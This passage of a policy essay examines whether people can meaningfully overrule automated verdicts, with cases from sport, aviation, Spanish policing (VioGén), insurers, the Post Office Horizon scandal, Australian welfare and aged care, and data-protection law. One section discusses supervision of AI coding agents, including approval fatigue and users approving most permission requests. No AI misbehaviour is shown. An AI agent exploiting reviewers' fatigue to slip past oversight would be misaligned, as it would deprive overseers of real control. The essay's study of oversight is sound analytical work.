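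The limit penalizes only mistaken challenges. Let *p* be the chance that the umpire was wrong, *G* the benefit of correcting the call and *K* the value of keeping the challenge for later. A challenge is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*. If a correction is worth twice as much as a saved challenge, *p* must be above one-third, and if it is worth half as much, above two-thirds. In a trial during the 2025 pre-season, players won about 52% of their challenges. Umpires call roughly 94% of pitches correctly, so random challenges would have succeeded about 6% of the time.

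Baseball had to redefine the strike zone before a machine could call it. The traditional zone depends on the batter's stance, while the automated one extends from 27% to 53.5% of his height. Baseball could make this change because the strike zone is whatever the sport agrees it is. Robodebt also substituted a measure that a machine could apply, but no agency can redefine what a person earned in a fortnight.

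The best-known failure of football's goal-line technology happened because officials took the lack of a signal to mean that there was no goal. On 17 June 2020 Aston Villa's goalkeeper carried the ball over his own goal line in a match against Sheffield United. The system should have sent a signal to the referee's watch, but players and a goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras. The referee received no signal and did not give a goal. The video assistant was allowed to check the incident but did not step in, and the match finished 0–0.

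The system's makers apologised and said that they had not seen such an obstruction in more than 9,000 matches. Villa avoided relegation by one point. If the goal had stood and every other result had been the same, they would have gone down instead of Bournemouth. The officials had a second source of evidence and permission to use it, but they had no reason to suspect that the machine had failed, because it also gives no signal when there is no goal.

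### The conditions that favour obedience

A ban on overruling the machine is easiest to justify when the machine answers a narrow question that its instruments can measure, such as whether a ball crossed a line, because they then miss almost no relevant facts. The ban is harder to justify when the question is whether a child is in danger, since many relevant facts can be missing from the data. Whether a claimant intended fraud, which MiDAS purported to decide, depends mostly on facts that no database holds.

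An institution also needs to know how often the machine is wrong, because the ratio that an official must achieve depends on it. Fast feedback reveals that error rate and shows whether people's overrides have been helping. In tennis, a replay settles the matter within seconds. In bail cases, a court waits months to learn the outcome and never learns it for people who are detained, so a court that bans overrides may not find out for years that the formula has become worse.

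| Decision | When errors become known | Time to decide | Does disobedience upset someone else's verdict? | Fallback if the machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Within a minute | Seconds | Yes | Controllers, and the crew's own eyes |
| Tennis line call | Almost at once | Seconds, or longer with a replay | No | The umpire, or replaying the point |
| Bail | Months later, and only for people released | Minutes or hours | No | The judge |
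| Screening a call about a child | Months later, mostly for families investigated | Long enough to read the file | No | Trained staff with the original records |
| Robodebt notice | Often years later, on appeal | Weeks | No | None before the debt took effect |

A lack of time strengthens the case for obedience only if the machine is reliable. A pilot with 20 seconds to act cannot investigate why TCAS issued an instruction to climb, so her overrides would be little better than guesses. But a short deadline doesn't make the machine more likely to be right. A missile-warning system with a high rate of false alarms would be as dangerous to obey with six minutes to decide as with 30.

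The need to coordinate can justify forbidding overrides even when a person would sometimes judge better than the machine. Even if the Tupolev's crew had excellent reasons to descend, they would have been wrong to do so once the other crew had orders to descend. This argument does not apply to bail or hiring, where one person's override does not turn a colleague's correct decision into a disaster. The case for a ban there rests on accuracy alone, and a court could instead take the right to override away from judges with poor records and leave it with the 10% who improve on the algorithm. Where officials hardly ever override, a ban would barely improve accuracy and would remove the chance to catch a corrupted input.

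Even where every other condition holds, people need instructions for when the machine gives no verdict or an absurd one. Officials can be forbidden to overrule close calls and still be required to act when the cameras are off, as long as they can tell the two situations apart. Goal-line technology could send the referee a separate signal whenever too few cameras have a view of the ball, so that he would know to ask for the video.

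## How does a right to overrule fade while it stays on paper?

A right to overrule fades when accepting a verdict becomes easier or safer for officials than questioning it. Something as ordinary as a staff target or a missing button can cause this, without any change in the law. The bans on overruling in tennis and aviation were deliberate, and somebody had weighed the machine's judgement against people's. A right may fade without anyone making that comparison, and the institution can go on telling the public that a person has the final say.

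### Habit and blame in Spanish policing

Since 2007 most Spanish police forces have used VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews her, checks other evidence and fills in a form. The software weights the answers, adds them up and converts the total into a risk level. Each level comes with protection measures that the police must take, from occasional phone calls to a round-the-clock guard.

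Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). This rule guards against the worse mistake, sending a woman in danger home with too little protection. But it also means every override creates work. An officer who raises a case from low to medium commits colleagues to patrols near the woman's home and workplace. The designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so the officer is also asking for more than the force had planned to provide.

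Few units have much time to spare. A New York Times investigation, which The Star republished in 2024, quotes a commander in Seville who receives about 20 new cases a day and a police union that describes officers each responsible for more than 100 victims. Agreeing with the software is also quicker, because it prompts the officer to accept or reject the result at the end of each assessment, and an officer who rejects it has to give reasons.

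Fear of blame may also lead officers to accept the algorithm's scores. An officer who accepts a low score can point to it if the woman is later attacked, but one who raises it will seldom get credit, because nobody can identify an attack that extra protection prevented. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, instead sees people blaming the system's failures on the humans who were meant to monitor it. If officers expected that, they would have a reason to override more often. Officers could also accept scores because of workload, habit or honest agreement, and we cannot tell from the interviews which reasons apply.

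Police were sceptical of VioGén at first, but using it soon became routine. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on it more when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their workload.

Judges were supposed to provide a second check, but they sometimes relied on the same score. In 2016 VioGén rated a 26-year-old woman near Seville at the lowest risk level after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a case against the state in 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a 2018 case in which a judge declined to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and the father killed both girls. A judge may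 take such a rating for an officer's considered opinion when the officer has only clicked to accept it.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Nearly every account of VioGén mentions that officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, and most take that figure, directly or indirectly, from the same source. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, takes it from Eticas, which takes it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also refers to a 2014 study. The Interior Ministry's own book about the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, also gives a figure of around 95% and cites Zurita. Officials gave the Times the same number in 2024, which could be a newer measurement or a repetition of the old one.

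The best-documented version of the figure is therefore more than a decade old. The ministry has since revised the form several times and replaced the whole system. A single measurement also cannot show that the right faded, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

The figure's meaning has changed in some retellings. Eticas at one point writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from officers leaving 95% of scores unchanged. That share of scores would go unchanged if every officer overrode one in 20, but also if 5% of officers made all the changes and the rest never used their right to override.

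Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because the score is based on the officer's own answers and already reflects her judgement. She can also change the result without overriding it. Under the current rules, officers may redo the initial form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. An officer who thinks the level is too low could change an answer she was unsure about, and this would not be counted as an override.

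Even so, 95% agreement is high for a prediction this uncertain. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study in which VioGén's developers measured its accuracy. Given one woman who would be attacked again and one who would not, the system gave the first a higher score 66% to 80% of the time. Two people independently judging the same set of such uncertain cases would probably disagree on more than one in 20.

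### What the homicide reviews show

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry declined to disclose their scores, so the Times reviewed reports that a judicial agency had released almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These listed the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which makes the share look much smaller than it was among the women whose scores are known.

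The ministry objected that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. Another reason for caution is that most women receive low scores. When the Times published its investigation, 83% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. If the scores had been worthless, roughly 83% of the women killed should have come from those levels too. The actual share was 56%, which suggests that the scores carried information, although the comparison is rough because the two groups come from different years.

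Killings are also too rare to be a fair test of individual officers. About 0.03% of the women who have reported violence since 2007 were killed, and an officer who carefully examined every low score would still have had little chance of finding the few cases that ended in murder.

Repeat attacks are a better test. According to the ministry, 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. In 2021, these levels contained about 45% and 42% of active cases. Together, these figures mean that between 9 and 10 women in every 100 had a negligible or low score and were then harmed again. If officers raised five scores in every 100, they could have reached only about half of these women, even if every raised score belonged to one of them. A low score was not necessarily a mistake, since low risk does not mean no risk. But the high acceptance rate cannot be explained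 by officers having almost nothing to correct.

Missing information explains some of the errors. In one 2022 case, a woman was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours told the Times that the police had not questioned them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Another woman repeatedly scored low because she was afraid and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After she got help from a specialist lawyer, who had the time and skill to find out more, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

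### The 2025 overhaul

Spain announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Police must now enter more information about each victim, and some victims receive a personalised protection plan.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June, abolishes the lowest risk level, "risk not appreciated", and leaves low, medium, high and extreme. It acknowledges that some women with that label went on to suffer attacks that could be serious. In 2021 the label covered 45% of active cases. Abolishing it corrected all the cases that had it at once, which officers could not have done by overriding one score at a time.

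The instruction makes the officer responsible for the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. However, she can still only raise the level, and a higher level brings mandatory measures. If these exceed what her unit can provide, she must now inform whoever controls the resources and record the shortfall in the system. That could make it easier to raise a score honestly when staff are short, or give her one more reason to leave it alone. Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as an attempt to give officers more room for judgement. Better information may help with that, but the incentives to accept the score are much the same.

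### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

An employer can discourage overrides more directly by measuring staff on how closely they follow the machine. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which managed care for older patients leaving hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%.

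For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, it would allow very few exceptions. An employee with 50 such patients would have a total margin of 10 days, and one patient who needed 10 extra days would use all of it. To approve another extension and still meet the target, she would have to send another patient home early. She would still be free to disagree with the algorithm, but she would risk missing her target.

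UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps families and carers plan, and said the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may make each decision and still have little freedom if her employer judges her by how far her decisions differ from the tool's predictions.

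The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth the same month. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The most useful evidence on override rights would be what happened to employees who missed the target.

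### The presumption that the computer was right

UK Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch was generally expected to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019, the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls.

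Sub-postmasters could in principle dispute a shortfall, but Horizon had no button for doing so. They had to accept the figure to close the accounts and keep trading, then raise any objection through a telephone helpline.

The courts could also overrule the figure, but the law favoured the computer's records. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The old rule had been a burden even when nobody doubted the records, and the presumption saved courts from hearing experts on routine records such as till receipts and telephone bills.

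A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs that contained the evidence needed. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, tried to do so in a civil case in 2007. He had no lawyer by the time of the trial and could not show what had gone wrong. The judge ordered him to pay a shortfall of about £26,000 and legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

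The presumption also rests on a system's general reliability, which is not the same as its reliability in a disputed case. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software makes an error in one account in 1,000. It is right 99.9% of the time, yet it produces 120 wrong accounts a year. If only 100 sub-postmasters a year steal, more than half of the suspicious accounts come from software errors. These numbers are invented, but any system that flags rare wrongdoing has this problem.

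Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how courts should treat computer records in criminal cases.

### A discretion that the software left out

Horizon's users at least had a helpline, but in Australia, software cancelled people's benefits without giving anyone a chance to make the decision the law called for at that point. This happened under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people for missing appointments or other requirements. The framework can suspend a payment automatically and eventually cancel it.

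A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over some payment cancellations, so that they could consider a person's circumstances first. The software went on cancelling payments as before. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

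Unlike in the Spanish case, no official was deferring to the machine. Training staff to be more sceptical would have changed nothing, because the process gave them no decision to make. People can use a legal discretion only if the process includes a step for it, such as a pause before the cancellation and a screen that shows the person's circumstances. Comparing the new law with the software's list of steps would have taken little effort and could have revealed the omission before the first cancellation.

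### One minute to decide

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft returning from a mission over Iraq as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had a working control for overruling the system and the authority to use it, but they had about a minute to decide. They appeared to be the target, so waiting seemed dangerous, and they shot the aircraft down.

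In 2004, a British board of inquiry found several reasons why the minute was of little use. The battery did not receive the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. It also lacked its normal communications link to headquarters, where staff had a wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

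Another reason to wait was available long before the minute began. A US Defense Science Board panel noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the war's main phase, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. A crew under apparent attack could hardly work this out in 60 seconds, but their commanders could have done so beforehand and required stronger evidence before a battery fired on a single track. When a deadline is too short for judgement, people have to use their judgement earlier, when they choose the default.

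### More requests than people can check

Sometimes each decision is easy enough to review, but there are too many of them. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that after staffing and budget cuts "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

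Rojas was describing his own view, and he attached conditions. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) should have as few privileges as possible and should run without a person only on networks that the department has analysed and continuously monitors. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans involved. Rojas's remark is unusually open. Another agency with the same shortage could keep the reviewers in its procedures and let them approve everything.

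Coding agents may ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Many requests are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But people who answer the same question all day also stop reading it, and Anthropic gave this "approval fatigue" as a reason for letting software screen the requests instead.

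People who supervise agents have little time to check each request carefully. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes a minute to understand, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. A person who supervises three such agents would need 20 hours a day.

People who approve fewer actions individually do not necessarily have less control. In another study, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and instead watched the work, stepping in when it went wrong. The figures do not measure whether they stepped in at the right moments or how many harmful actions they missed.

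### How to read an override rate

A low override rate does not prove that people have stopped thinking, because an accurate system also produces one. In the notation of the broken-leg problem, where *a* is the system's accuracy and *h* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right verdicts that a reviewer overrides, the override rate is

(1 − *a*)*h* + *af*.

Very different combinations can give the same result. Each row below describes 1,000 verdicts with an override rate of 5%:

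| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with an accurate system | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Mostly passive, with a poor system | 300 | 30 | 20 | 290 |
| Overriding at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

The first reviewer removes most of the errors, the second barely helps, and the third makes matters worse. If an institution publishes only its 5% override rate, readers can't tell which of these reviewers it employs. A higher rate is no more informative on its own, since the bail judges who overrode 18% of recommendations mostly did worse than the algorithm.

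The most direct way to tell these reviewers apart is to plant errors. If a manager slips 20 wrong verdicts into the queue, the attentive reviewer should catch about 18, the passive reviewer two, and the random reviewer one. The manager also needs to count how many correct verdicts each reviewer overrides, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays they examine.

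Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows how the system fails. Reviewers may also be more alert if they suspect a test. The manager must also withdraw each planted verdict before it affects anyone. Accidental errors avoid the first two problems. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County were an accidental test, which the staff partly passed.

Very short review times can show that reviewers are signing off on decisions without examining them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, nobody could have read a patient's file in that time. Longer times are weaker evidence, because a slow reviewer might be reading carefully or might be doing something else.

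Reversals on appeal come from real cases, but only those where someone objected. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. As with the appeals in Michigan, the 90% is a reason to investigate, but it is not the algorithm's error rate.

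An institution can get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of verdicts, including those that nobody challenged, and having someone reinvestigate them without seeing the machine's answer. In Spain, the police could ask officers in a sample of cases to record their own risk level before the software shows its score, and give the woman whichever level of protection is higher. Agudo recommends that people state their decision before they see the machine's. If officers' first opinions matched the score 95% of the time, the old figure would look like genuine agreement. If they matched it only 70% of the time, and officers then accepted the score anyway, most of the disagreement would be disappearing once officers saw the score.

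## Which rules and designs have kept the right to overrule alive?

No law or design has a strong record of preserving the right to overrule automated verdicts inside a working agency. Laws have mostly protected the formal right. The best evidence on people's practical ability to overrule comes from experiments, in which they missed fewer errors when they had to give their own answer first, or when errors were common enough to keep them alert.

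### Officials may not shut their ears

In England and other common-law countries, an official with discretion under a statute may not let a fixed policy decide every case. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but had decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so it received no grant for them. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many applications needs a policy, even one so precise that it amounts to a rule. But he said an official must not "shut his ears to an application" from someone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost on this point because officials had listened to its arguments. A Northern Irish court still called the passage "memorable" in a judgment published by Judiciary NI (2025).

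Applicants have a right to be heard even if their argument would probably fail. Capsticks' *Discretion restated* describes a case in which the High Court found that an authority had unlawfully closed its mind, but refused a remedy because the applicant would very probably have got the same answer. The Court of Appeal allowed an appeal and restated that decision makers must be willing to consider whatever an applicant wishes to say.

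If Parliament has given an agency discretion, the agency can use a formula as its starting point but cannot make the formula final on its own authority. This protection has a large gap, because a legislature can write the formula into law and leave officials no discretion. The rule also requires only that officials listen, and a hearing is worth little if the official always accepts the automated result.

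Courts can sometimes strike down a formula even when it is written into law. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, discusses a 2020 ruling on Universal Credit, a British benefit that falls as monthly earnings rise. The regulations counted all pay received in each assessment month so that the calculation would be easy to automate. If payday fell on a weekend, an employer might pay early, and two salaries would then be counted in one month.

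Suppose a woman earns £1,000 a month, and her benefit falls by 63p for every pound she earns above £300. Normally she loses £441 a month, or £882 over two months. If both salaries arrive in the first month, she loses £1,071, because she can use the £300 exemption only once. The government defended the rule of counting pay in the month it arrives as a simple way to handle millions of claims. The Court of Appeal called the result "perverse" and held that no reasonable decision maker could justify it. But caseworkers never gained the power to correct an award, and claimants had to go to court to get the rule changed.

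### When a score counts as a decision

European data-protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision rather than to the official. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

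In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a possible way around Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another company's employee signs the refusal. The case involved a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to question, since SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

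The SCHUFA test is based on how much people rely on a score, which is closer to the effective override right than a test of who signed the form. But reliance is hard to prove from a high rate of agreement alone. In February 2025, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports, the same court helped people who want to contest a score by ruling that they are entitled to a genuine explanation and that a complex description of the algorithm is not enough.

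The UK, by contrast, has loosened its restriction on fully automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* sums up the regulator's view as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The general restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, an organisation may fully automate other significant decisions if it tells people, lets them make representations, offers meaningful human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Ministers can vary these safeguards by regulation.

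An organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a token reviewer. The law firm Wiggin explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. What "meaningful" requires depends partly on guidance that the regulator published for consultation in March. Burges Salmon (2026) expected a statutory code of practice to follow later in the year.

In practice, the British approach will often let a verdict take effect first and bring in a person only if somebody objects. This avoids much pointless review, but it depends on people noticing the decision and having the energy to contest it. Many of the claimants Michigan accused of fraud never saw a notice. The British rules are less than a year old, so it is too early to say how many wrong decisions they will correct.

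The EU's AI Act adds that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

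### Australia removes an override and argues about it

Australia abolished an override after Robodebt and is now debating whether to restore it. Since 1 November 2025, algorithms in the Integrated Assessment Tool have determined how much home care the government funds for an older person and how urgently. An assessor asks the questions and enters the answers but cannot change the result. A Senate inquiry heard that the government chose to remove the assessors' override before its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The health department argues that funding is limited and that standardisation distributes it consistently.

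Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review then rose almost sixfold. Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 results they ruled on (59%) and upheld the other 92. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% covers only people who objected, and nobody has measured the tool's overall error rate.

In July 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has understated someone's needs. The bill would also require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessments, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, claims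 that Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls unsubstantiated. If the cost estimate were right, assessors would have to raise many results, which would mean either that the tool often understates need or that assessors are too generous.

Rae offered a narrower route, in which the official who finalises an assessment could refer unusual cases to the head of the department. But in October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department only "noted" this recommendation. In November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation (Yesil,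 *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government expects its own route to open in January 2027.

Broader reform is also slow. In July 2026, ministers promised a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*), three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one. That September, Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill that would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, keep a human override for high-risk decisions and offer a fast review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, much as the common-law rule does, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Private members' bills rarely become law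 in Australia without government support.

### Do oversight duties ask too much of people?

Restoring an override will not help much if officials cannot recognise a wrong verdict. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms. He argues that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably. Requiring oversight can then be worse than not requiring it, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the clerk who failed to correct it.

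Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had seen this justification and a democratic process had approved it. An algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy should fail this review, however many people supervise it.

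The evidence on bail judges supports Green's pessimism, but the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who could check the original records, are a counterexample. Green's proposal would at least make an agency explain what information its staff can find that the machine lacks. The proposal would need its public stage to work, because an agency can write a misleading justification, as happened in Robodebt's proposal to Cabinet. If the government had had to publish its averaging method and seek approval, welfare lawyers could have pointed out the problem before the first debt notice went out.

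The EDPS made a similar criticism in 2025, when it listed mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Another is that a system will hand over to a person when it can't handle a case. In 2018 a British regulator raised concerns about Babylon's health chatbot, which had missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks instead of passing the patient on.

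Designers also assume that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. Boeing relied on pilots to cope if the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control went wrong, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS blames limited transparency and inadequate training. That is, if anything, too mild, because Boeing had not told the first crew's airline that the system existed. The other assumptions on the list are that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that the supervisor has real authority.

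Two of the EDPS's recommendations go beyond training people to be sceptical. The first is that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions should treat the system as though it were deciding alone. The second is that a benefits system should pass a case to a person when it finds conflicting income records, whereas Robodebt turned such conflicts into debts.

### Designs for different failures

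Institutions have tried several ways to make a formal right usable. They address different problems, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One-way override | Pressure to reduce protection or help | None measured |
| Hardship clause | A lawful rule with a disproportionate result | None that isolates the clause |
| Written reasons | Careless overrides or careless agreement | A laboratory experiment |
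| Judgement recorded first | Being swayed by the machine's answer | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Lapsed attention when errors are rare | Laboratory search tasks |
| Halt threshold | The same error repeated on a large scale | Suggestive in one market, poor in another |
| Expiry date | A commitment that outlives its reasons | Suggestive, from surveillance law |
| Regular practice | Loss of the skill needed to disagree | Indirect |

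The Australian Senate's bill allows overrides only upward, just as Spanish police can raise a VioGén score but not lower it. This prevents managers under budget pressure from using overrides to cut people's help. No study has measured whether this restriction reduces harm in either country. It also protects only the person whose case the official is reviewing. If the budget is fixed, moving one pensioner up the queue moves others down, and if assessors raise everybody's priority, the ranking becomes useless.

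A hardship clause lets officials depart from a rule when its result would be seriously unfair. The Netherlands added one after its tax authority had ruined thousands of families by reclaiming childcare benefits. Software helped select claims for checking, but the harshness came largely from how officials and courts read the law. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it if it lacked proof of payment for even a small part of its own share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court abandoned this all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. In 2020 Parliament passed a law that added the hardship clause and let officials reduce disproportionate demands. That December a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a few weeks later.

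It is hard to tell how much the clause has achieved, because the court had already removed the worst feature of the rule. The state has since paid large sums in compensation, but these payments correct old decisions and do not show that the clause prevents new ones. A hardship clause is also meant for exceptions, so if thousands of families qualify, the legislature should change the rule rather than make each family request an exception.

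Requiring written reasons for an override discourages favouritism, but it also makes agreement the easy choice. Poland's caseworkers had to justify changing a profile, and they changed fewer than one in 100, according to figures that the campaign group Panoptykon published in 2015. Heavy workloads may explain much of that. An agency could remove the imbalance by requiring a sentence of reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some support for this. In a simulated flying task, students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of over-reliance on an unreliable automated aid. Making students answer for their speed did not have this benefit. Written reasons are therefore likely to help only if someone reads them and judges whether the decision was right, since staff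 can paste the same sentence into every file.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's has stronger support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the dermatologists who used CORA still gave up right answers for its wrong ones, even though they had answered first.

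Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention and may also help them do so. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of an accurate system likewise encounter few errors. Planting errors makes them less rare, but it may also lead reviewers to reject more correct verdicts. The effect may be smaller for reading benefits files, which is a different task from searching images.

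An expiry date should apply to the commitment, so that the institution has to decide again whether to keep it. At Balancer, the power to pause expired instead, while the code it protected remained in use. The US Congress put an expiry date on the surveillance law that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, then renewed the law several times with little change. When it came up again in June 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline probably helped, but the disclosures gave opponents an argument. A formula with an expiry date may likewise survive every renewal until someone produces evidence that it is failing.

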